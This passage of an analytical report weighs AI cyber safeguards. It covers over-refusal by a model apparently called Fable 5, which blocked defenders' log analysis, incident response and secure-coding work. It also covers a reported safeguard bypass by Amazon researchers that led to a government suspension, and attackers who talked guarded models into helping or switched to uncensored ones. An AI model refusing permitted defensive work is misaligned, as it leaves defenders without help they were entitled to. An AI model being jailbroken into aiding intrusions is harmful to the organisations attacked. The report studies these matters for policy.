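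This is a fair answer to anyone who uses Fable 5 for general work and occasionally does security work. It is less helpful to a full-time defender, who may get little of the new model's improvement in the work that matters to them. The older model can also refuse. In *Permission Denied*, a protein-design task had already gone to Opus 4.8, which refused the same content.

### What users reported, and what Anthropic changed

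Security researchers complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* also reports that Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards.

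When Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, first tested the model, his requests for routine incident response and basic forensic work were redirected to Opus 4.8, according to an article carried by longform.social. O'Connor (2026), in *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, reports much the same after several weeks with the model, which the threat researcher Thomas Roccia also tested. O'Connor praises its general ability but says that anything with a hint of security went back to Opus 4.8, as did some questions unrelated to security.

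Roccia's main example was a program that scans hidden websites on the dark web. Anthropic classes dark-web research as low-risk dual use, so the safety margin was likely to block it. But secure coding and incident response are on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so blocking them is a false positive even by the company's own rules.

The complaints don't show how often safeguards block defenders, because people rarely post about requests that went through. But several experienced people describe similar problems with everyday tasks, so an occasional glitch is unlikely to be the cause. Anthropic then made the safeguards even stricter with the classifier it added after the Amazon report.

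Anthropic loosened its safeguards on September 1 with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that ordinary users may now search source code for vulnerabilities, but not compiled programs, the form that customers receive. Anthropic drew this line because attackers more often have to work without the source code. It acknowledges that people also search compiled programs for harmless reasons. For example, a hospital that wants to check a supplier's product before installing it usually has only the compiled version.

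To test the change, Anthropic sampled real security-related sessions with two older models and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. This is a better measure than the 5% figure because it covers only defensive work. However, Anthropic ran the test itself, and the sample would miss defenders who had already stopped using Claude.

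According to The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*, Anthropic also reported 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. That is a large improvement for programmers. But the figure includes correct interventions and is another average over all users of the tool, so the improvement for security teams could be larger or smaller.

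Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of safeguard interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A developer that blocks too much loses customers, which gives it some reason to correct its mistakes, but those customers may already have moved to a model with weaker safeguards.

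### The break-in at Hugging Face

A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for people to download, shows how a block can affect defenders during a real attack. The intruders were the OpenAI agents described earlier, which broke in during a hacking test, though Hugging Face did not know that when it published its account. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders uploaded a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the company's machines. They then collected passwords and keys and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

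Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of language models that sort through its security alerts. The team then had to reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried to analyse the log with leading models hosted by other companies, but the requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them.

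The students in the Scale AI study had no refusals for log analysis, most likely because their requests contained nothing dangerous. A student might ask how to search a log for failed logins, whereas Hugging Face's log was full of working attack code. The logs that matter most in an emergency are the most likely to set off a classifier, so a low average refusal rate for log analysis can be misleading. Attackers can also exploit refusals by planting material that makes a defender's model stop its analysis.

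The Hugging Face team switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines. They used it to rebuild the timeline, work out which passwords and keys the agents had accessed, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and attack data from being sent to an outside provider, which would have been a good reason to avoid a hosted model even without the blocks.

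Hugging Face does not name the providers or say how long their blocks delayed its team. "Hours instead of days" compares AI with manual work, so it does not measure that delay. The documented harm is that the team unexpectedly had to change tools in the middle of an emergency. The company describes the episode as a gap that defenders should plan for, and adds that it is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

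Hugging Face advises having a capable model tested and ready to run before an incident. It was unusually well placed to improvise because hosting AI models is its business. The clinic from the earlier example has no machine that could run GLM-5.2 and nobody who knows how to set it up. If a hosted model refused to read its logs, the clinic would have to find another provider or pay a specialist while the intruder was still in its network.

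## What happened when governments restricted security tools and models?

Governments have sometimes restricted a whole security technology at once. This leaves defenders fewer ways around the restriction than an AI model's refusal does, because a refusal blocks one request, and the user can often reword it or use another tool.

Until the late 1990s the United States treated exports of strong encryption like exports of weapons. American firms could freely sell browsers abroad only if the secret keys were short enough for someone with plenty of computers to find by trying them all. In 1995 a French researcher did this in eight days. The government lifted most of the limits in 2000, but many programs kept the weak "export" option. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using it and then read the traffic, so the restriction was still weakening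 security 15 years after it ended. It may also have helped US intelligence agencies read useful messages, but outsiders can't measure that benefit.

### The controls on "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the list of controlled items. The French and British governments had proposed the new controls out of concern for human rights, according to joint comments posted by the digital rights group EFF (2015). The controls were aimed at companies such as Gamma International and Hacking Team, which, Threatpost reported, made software that governments used to monitor citizens.

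The definition of intrusion software covered much more than spyware. eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* summarises it as software that is designed to get round detection tools or protective measures, and that extracts or changes data or runs outside code. The malicious picture in the clinic example could meet that definition whether a thief sends it to the clinic or a researcher sends it to the software company as proof of the flaw.

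The agreement controlled the products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. In export law, "technology" includes know-how, so an explanation of how to turn a flaw into a working exploit could need a licence. A good vulnerability report often contains such an explanation.

Wassenaar members write their own national rules, and the US draft was unusually strict. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published it in May 2015 and proposed that applicants submit a letter explaining what their product could do (BIS 2015). According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, an American would have needed a licence in most cases to share this kind of know-how with a foreigner. EFF pointed out that Britain's rules did not affect vulnerability reporting or fuzzing, the technique of feeding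 a program malformed files, while the US draft might cover both.

Google (2015) objected that a global company has to be able to share information about intrusion software with its own engineers in any country. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the wording overbroad and vague, and wrote that the bureau's later clarifications had not helped. Some supporters of the controls thought researchers had misread them. Privacy International wrote in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the controls placed no limits on researching, developing or selling exploits. But a company that faces criminal penalties has to plan for the stricter reading. After hundreds of critical comments, the bureau abandoned the draft in July 2015, so American researchers never had to work under it.

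Japan had already adopted the controls, which disrupted a hacking contest there. Mobile Pwn2Own, planned for that November, invited researchers to break into phones. HP's Zero Day Initiative normally bought every flaw the contestants used and immediately gave the details to the phone makers. HP withdrew because it saw no quick way to get licences for those transfers. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, told Threatpost that HP had spent about $1 million on legal fees, a figure HP would not confirm. Ruiu and HP both said Canada's version of the controls was much clearer.

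Ruiu planned to hold the contest with another sponsor, and the Zero Day Initiative returned to Tokyo in 2016 under a new owner. The documented harm is the loss of a sponsor for one year, plus the legal costs. It is unclear whether phone makers learned of fewer flaws as a result.

In December 2017, four years after adopting the text, Wassenaar's members amended it to exempt know-how shared to report a vulnerability or respond to an incident. Katie Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that helped renegotiate the text, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the original wording had covered this work by accident.

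The United States adopted the controls in October 2021, and the rule took effect the following March. It lets companies send most of these tools to most countries without a licence, but still requires one for embargoed countries and for many government customers in countries that the United States considers a security risk.

Some evidence suggests that the controls hindered their intended targets. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with supplying spyware to Turkey without an export licence. The group, whose spyware was once associated with Gamma, had become insolvent the year before, during the investigation. Other spyware firms stayed in business, so this does not show that governments spied on fewer people. The controls are also unlikely to hinder criminals who share exploits online, because they do not apply for licences.

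### Germany's law on hacking tools

In August 2007 Germany made it a crime to prepare for certain hacking offences by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. Security workers feared that this covered password crackers and network scanners, which they used every day. Some German developers took their tools offline or moved them to websites abroad.

In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court declined to hear complaints from a security company's manager, a university teacher and a computer user because it found that the law did not threaten their work. The court held that the law covers a program only if its developer intended it for crime, even if criminals find it useful. This interpretation protected ordinary security tools, but developers had spent two years unable to be sure of it. Nobody has shown that the law prevented attacks, and criminals could still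 download the same tools from other countries.

The German court and the Wassenaar negotiators both stopped judging a tool or a report only by what it could do, and also considered why somebody had made or shared it. That is harder with an AI model, because millions of people use the same model for different purposes.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced AI models before release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the release in advance and heard no objection.

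On the evening of June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to an Anthropic source, the government called the company at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

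The legal basis for the order was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but negotiations ended the order before the lawsuit could. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 with the stricter classifier described earlier.

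According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

### Why did the government act?

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) cited a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this suspicion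 in their talks about the order.

Officials also distrusted Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said its chief executive had refused to fix a serious weakness. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) and said that officials gave no details in their first call.

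There is a reasonable case for a pause. Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and only safeguards kept the public from using those skills. If outsiders could get past some of those safeguards within three days of release, others might soon find a more serious weakness. This argument applies even if Amazon's researchers obtained nothing dangerous.

But the order fits that argument poorly. It singled out foreigners, although an American criminal could have exploited the same weakness. Officials then let Fable 5 return with a classifier aimed mainly at the technique Amazon had reported. That classifier would do less against undiscovered weaknesses. The continued limits on Mythos 5 make more sense if officials were worried about foreign access to the model with fewer safeguards.

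An official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, which would explain why the order covered only Anthropic. But the government was also in a dispute with the company over military uses of AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the defence secretary celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the dispute.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export office, said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments did not review it, and that Kessler said the law did not require them to. Members of Congress had already asked for the factual basis and the technical evaluation in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

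### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was its own test, in which weaker models reproduced the results in Amazon's report. Anthropic said eight models could write the same exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, which no US order can take back from people who have already downloaded it. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak would probably score zero on the company's draft severity scale.

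Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at the company's request, gives it some outside support. She describes the work in the report as ordinary repair and argues that nobody can remove the ability without making the model worse at defence, but she does not describe repeating the test on other models. More than 100 security leaders signed an open letter making similar claims, but according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read the report.

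Administration officials gave a very different account, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The officials have published no evidence for this, but Anthropic's comparison does not completely rule it out, because the flaws in the report were easy enough for weaker models to find. The results therefore cannot show how far the more advanced model would have got with harder flaws.

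A better test would use the same technique to ask Fable 5 for flaws that only Mythos could find. If the safeguards blocked the requests, or if Fable 5 did no better than GPT-5.5, the administration's account would be hard to believe. Neither side has published such a test. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that government testers found its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

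### What defenders lost

The signatories of the open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director argued that security teams needed these models to find and fix flaws before attackers did. SC Media reports that Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, thought the letter contradicted itself. The signatories described Mythos-class models as good but not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. If they are right, the order kept little from attackers, but defenders also lost little because they could switch to GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model.

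Many defenders already used other models for much of their security work because Fable 5's safeguards blocked it. They would mainly have lost the time it took to switch and Fable 5's help with other programming. The partners using Mythos 5 had more to lose, but some still had the older Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names Cisco and Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment.

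The clearest case of interrupted defensive work is in Europe. Anthropic had invited ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to join Glasswing, but withdrew the offer after the order. ENISA received Mythos 5 about three months late, by which time Anthropic had a newer version. The order was only one cause of the delay. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the two sides also spent months negotiating the terms of access.

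Defenders still faced some difficulties after the order was lifted. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* predicted that the new classifier would make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. But none of these accounts identifies a flaw that went unfixed or a break-in that succeeded because a defender had lost access to the model.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

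While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave the model to organisations that the government had approved. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were about 20 of them.

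OpenAI's own tests gave only limited grounds for alarm. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) puts the model below the company's Critical threshold. It also criticises this kind of government process for keeping the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

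Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the model after technical testing and that OpenAI scheduled its general release for July 9. Defenders outside the approved group therefore waited 13 days for the new model and kept access to GPT-5.5 in the meantime. The government's request may not account for the whole delay, because OpenAI wrote that its own uncertainty about the model was a reason for a phased release.

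### Were these restrictions false positives?

In the table, a restriction is a false positive if what it restricted was in fact harmless, even if the restriction was reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

| Restriction | Time until correction | False positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Decades | Yes for ordinary users, though the limits may have helped US intelligence |
| Wassenaar controls | Four years | Yes for vulnerability reports and hacking contests, no for spyware sold to repressive governments |
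| German law | Two years | Yes where it frightened developers of ordinary security tools |
| Fable 5 | 19 days | Probably, on the public evidence |
| Mythos 5 | 14 days for the first partners, longer for others | Not as a judgement of the model's ability, but unclear for the vetted partners who lost it |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days | Probably, if officials thought it dangerous; they may only have wanted time to test it |

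The judgement on Fable 5 concerns the model with its safeguards. Anthropic itself says that the underlying model, Mythos 5, finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Later evidence on GPT-5.6 is also fairly reassuring, since GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the British government's Zero Energy network.

The absence of a disaster is very weak evidence about how dangerous Fable 5 was. If leaving it online for those 19 days had carried a 5% chance of a serious attack, many people would have thought that risk worth preventing. But even without the order, there would have been a 95% chance of no serious attack. Its safe return in July is also weak evidence, because Anthropic had changed the safeguards by then.

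Only the evidence from June could show whether officials were right, and most of it is secret. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the government to write down its findings before it suspends a widely used model, and to send them to Congress within 48 hours. Such orders would also expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence, though the Fable 5 order ended sooner. In early August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework for future models. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration declined to publish the text, so developers and defenders cannot check the next restriction against it.

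## Do mistaken restrictions cost defenders more than attackers?

The second premise of the case for a higher bar is that attackers can get round a refusal more easily than defenders can. A hospital's security engineer, for example, may need to get an infected server working by morning when the hospital has approved only two AI suppliers and privacy rules forbid sending patient data to anyone else.

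The premise also depends on the attacker's replacement model being nearly as useful as the one that refused, and on real systems being less well protected when defenders lose help.

### Two versions of the argument

Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research team, says refusals impose a "safety penalty" on defenders alone. Most security teams can't afford to run a leading model themselves, so they depend on a few providers, whose safeguards get stricter as the models get better at hacking. Attackers choose a model that doesn't refuse. Talos thinks that the penalty was justified while hosted models were far ahead of open-weight ones, but that the gap has now mostly closed.

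Talos's evidence about attackers is thin. It writes that state-sponsored hackers moved to models on their own machines after developers banned them, but gives no source. In the British government's tests, open-weight models were also four to seven months behind on hacking, which is a long time at the current pace. Cisco, which owns Talos, sells security products to the kind of companies Talos is advising.

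Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that each of the main kinds of safeguard fails against a determined attacker. Removing exploits from the training data doesn't help much, because a model can work out an attack from its general coding skill. Anyone who can retrain a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Filters that judge one request at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps, and limits on access stop working once people can download an equally good model. An attacker with thousands of targets can also profit even if most attempts fail.

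Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should build hacking agents first, but they would sort the agents into tiers by measured skill and keep the dangerous ones inside isolated, closely monitored copies of real systems. Developers would then use the results to train and release separate agents that can only detect and repair flaws. An independent researcher who needs an exploit would gain little from this plan, which supports developing hacking skills more than it supports lifting restrictions on them.

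The paper also assumes a technically sophisticated criminal who lacks only labour. Such a person can easily switch models, so the paper's pessimistic conclusions about safeguards may not apply to less skilled attackers.

Campbell and colleagues also assert that attackers with unrestricted tools face no friction, but they studied student defenders, not attackers. Even the open-weight model in their study refused some requests, so an attacker may have to modify a downloaded model or find one that is already modified.

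### What refused attackers did next

The most direct evidence comes from records that attackers left behind by mistake. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes a Spanish-speaking hacker who wanted to break into small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. As the argument predicts, the hacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade a guarded model to help, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. The hacker's agent took a database of more than 1,300 users from at least one app.

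Another attacker in the same collection, who had little programming knowledge and apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs, had a model build a tool for flooding targets with traffic. The model began to resist further requests when the purpose became clear, but the basic tool already worked by then. The attacker kept arguing with the model, and Talos does not report that they switched to another one.

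Most of the attackers Talos studied had little reason to stop using guarded models, because they could persuade the models to help without sophisticated tricks. This is a serious failure of the safeguards, but it also undermines the claim that attackers have already moved to other models. If they still rely on the same products as defenders, better safeguards would make their work harder.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a third case. A Chinese-speaking hacker used the Chinese model DeepSeek to choose targets and attack them automatically. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 infers that such controls probably pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek, but it doesn't establish whether the hacker ran into them before starting to use DeepSeek.

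The attacks that DeepSeek ran all failed, because the targets either required a login or lacked a setting that the exploit needed. The hacker's manual attacks took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 also found signs that the hacker had used OpenAI's coding tool in folders for developing exploits. OpenAI's guarded model may have contributed to the attacks that worked, but no conversations survived to confirm or rule this out.

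In a fourth case, a hacker used Claude to steal data from Mexican government agencies. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* reports that the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude stopped answering some requests. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* reports that the hacker wanted advice on moving through networks and avoiding detection. OpenAI said that its tools had refused and that it had banned the accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). If so, ChatGPT did not make up for Claude's refusals. But Claude had already helped a great deal, and the breach exposed about 195 million records.

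Four cases are too few to show how often attackers switch. Investigators also hear mostly about attackers who carried on, since those who give up after a refusal leave no break-in to investigate. Each AI company sees only its own part of an attack, which an OpenAI investigator called "just a glimpse" in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Evidence that attackers use several models doesn't show that refusals made them switch. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that they may use different models at different stages of their work, which they might do even if no model ever refused.

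### What switching costs an attacker

Unskilled criminals may not look for another model. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied how online criminal communities use AI, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts. They found that low-skilled criminals gained little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. Most of those who adopted AI used mainstream products rather than tools built for crime, and the researchers saw encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm.

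The same finding means that a refusal has a limited effect on beginners, because they too can find a substitute by going back to ready-made scripts. The study appeared in March 2026, before British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, and it doesn't cover state hackers or serious organised crime.

Skilled attackers can switch more easily but may lose capability. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, judged in 2026 that open-weight models sped up expert attackers but could not run a fully automated campaign on request. Attackers also work hard to use the leading hosted models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who automatically register premium accounts, pool them and replace them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to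 reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. Attackers would have less reason to do this if a free download were just as good, although stolen or trial accounts also spare them from paying for computing.

A company that hosts a model can investigate its users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that was also reportedly used for phishing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year for malicious hacking. It covers what people did before the ban, so it doesn't show how many came back or moved elsewhere.

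Banned attackers can sometimes regain access easily. Anthropic found that a politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made the activity look like the customers' own. A stolen key gets round a ban but doesn't by itself switch off the model's safeguards.

Attackers can also move to an older model from the same company. All the malicious hacking Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. The stricter safeguards on Fable may have worked, or attackers may have avoided them by choosing a less guarded Claude model. Fable was also public for less than three months of that period, and Anthropic could have missed some misuse.

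Even if attackers eventually find an equal substitute for a restricted model, the delay can give defenders time to install patches, but only where open-weight models have not yet caught up. Refusing to explain a common piece of malware barely delays a capable attacker, who can use another program instead.

### Which defenders can switch?

Defenders can use open-weight models as well. After the Hugging Face break-in, hosted models refused to help, so the company switched to an open one. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that this shows how open models make defence easier. The case also shows that at least one defender could keep working after hosted models refused. Lawfare adds that American companies have other reasons to choose Chinese open-weight models, since they are cheaper, run on a company's own hardware and have proved capable at security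 work.

Cisco Talos lists four ways for companies to get around an AI model's refusals. A company can run a model on its own machines, rent machines to run a model of its choice, or automatically send refused requests to a smaller model that it controls. Companies in the same industry could also pay for a shared model. Talos warns that buying the necessary chips can take months and that most security teams lack the staff to run them.

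The table gives a judgement of how much different defenders lose.

| Defender | What makes switching hard | Likely cost of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | Supplier approval and data rules | Low if they have approved a second model in advance |
| Volunteer maintainers | Little spare time or money | Low for finding more flaws if reports are already piling up, higher for writing patches |
| Independent researchers | Small budgets for hardware | Moderate to high, because many need the exploit work that some models refuse most often |
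| Incident responders | Urgent deadlines and confidential logs | High, since the intruder may still be inside |
| Automated agents | They may be unable to reword a request or choose another model | Potentially high, because nobody may notice that a step is missing |

Telling a defensive agent that it is authorised to analyse threats may make refusals more likely. Campbell and colleagues say developers will probably include such statements in an agent's instructions, and in their study, requests containing them were refused more often. They didn't test agents, so the effect on agents is a prediction. A developer can reduce the problem by making the agent report every refusal or pass the refused request to another model.

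A large firm may be well protected in an ordinary week but badly exposed in an emergency, because it can approve a second supplier over several months but not during an attack on a Saturday night. Planning ahead therefore matters more than whether a substitute exists.

### How many refusals is one blocked attack worth?

Researchers have measured how often models refuse defenders in particular tests and how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Nobody has measured what share of refused attackers switch to another model, how much help they lose, or what share of refused defenders find a substitute. The claim that refusals leave systems less secure is also untested, because no study has compared break-ins at organisations that models often refused with break-ins at those they rarely refused.

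An example with invented numbers shows how much these unknowns matter. Suppose a model receives 1,000 security requests, 10 of them malicious. A filter blocks 9 of the malicious requests and 12% of the 990 defensive ones, or about 119. The 12% is close to the rate Campbell and colleagues found among the students.

If no blocked attacker gets the same help elsewhere, the filter stops 9 malicious requests and refuses 119 defensive ones. It then does more good than harm only if stopping one malicious request prevents more harm than refusing 13 defensive ones causes. If 80% of blocked attackers get the same help elsewhere, the filter effectively stops only 1.8 malicious requests, and the 13 rises to 66.

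Defenders who find substitutes bring it down again. The table assumes that a substitute works perfectly and costs nothing.

| Defenders who find a substitute | No attackers do | Half of attackers do | 80% of attackers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 26 | 66 |
| Half | 7 | 13 | 33 |
| 80% | 3 | 5 | 13 |

When both sides switch equally often, the figure stays at 13. The argument that the burden is unequal therefore depends on attackers switching more often than defenders, or losing less when they switch, and not just on their being able to switch.

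The result also changes if the substitute gives attackers less help. Suppose 80% of blocked attackers switch to a substitute that gives them three-quarters of the help they wanted, while no defender switches. The filter then has the same effect as completely stopping 3.6 malicious requests, and the figure falls from 66 to 33.

Refusing 66 legitimate requests to block one malicious request may still be worthwhile. If each refusal costs a defender half an hour at $100 an hour, 66 refusals cost $3,300. Blocking the malicious request would justify that cost if it lowered the chance of a $200,000 break-in by at least 1.65 percentage points.

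Some refusals do more harm than a lost half hour. Suppose one of the 119 comes during an attack and lets the intruder do another $50,000 of damage. If 80% of attackers switch, the cost for each malicious request actually stopped rises from $3,300 to about $31,000. To be worthwhile, blocking that request would then have to lower the chance of the break-in it was meant to help by almost 16 percentage points. The refusal during the attack costs more than the other 118 together. A developer could therefore remove most of the harm to defenders by preventing refusals during emergencies, even if its average refusal rate hardly changed.

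## Can verified access spare defenders the cost?

A developer can prevent many refusals, including during emergencies, by finding out beforehand who its users are. Otherwise it has to set one rule for everybody. Verified access loosens the safeguards for people the developer has checked, so the developer can decide who may do what with a model instead of choosing between restricting the model and releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) reported that the leading AI companies were converging on this approach.

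### One flaw, three levels of access

OpenAI announced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. By May it had three levels. Everyone could use the standard GPT-5.5, verified defenders got the same model with looser filters, and some defenders of critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the models responded at these levels to two requests about a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

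The first request was for a proof of concept, which a defender could use to check that a patch works. Standard GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit but offered other help, such as a scanner to find affected versions. For a verified defender, the model wrote the exploit and a small vulnerable server to test it on.

The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. This time the model also refused the verified defender, but offered to help check the defender's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and demonstrated it on a test server. The request, as OpenAI printed it, contained a web address but no evidence that the user had permission to attack the site. The safety of GPT-5.5-Cyber's answer therefore depended on OpenAI's earlier checks and on the user's honesty afterwards.

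In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak, with a Blue level for most defenders and a Red level for offensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol fulfilled 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only to Red users, fulfilled 95.0%.

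The test covers the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence. But it suggests that Blue approval makes almost no difference to someone who needs exploits. Blue removes the separate filters, but the model's training still leads it to refuse.

### The current rules

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single tier until October 2026, when the company divided it into three. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's, using the rules both companies had published by early December.

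| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, testing patches | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business check, sign-in with more than a password |
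| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of real security work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | The same security rules and more, plus a review with the US government |

A hardware security key is a small device that the user needs to sign in, so a stolen password is not enough. For Red Team Access, a company's own testers have to name their team leader, prove that the company has an established security programme, and show certificates, public research or an edited test report. Anthropic still prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

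OpenAI loosens the safeguards on its newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red users. Its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval, and Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of customers would get it at first. Anthropic offers its strongest models more widely. Even an individual with Defense Access can use Claude Mythos 5.2, though with tighter safeguards than in the higher tiers.

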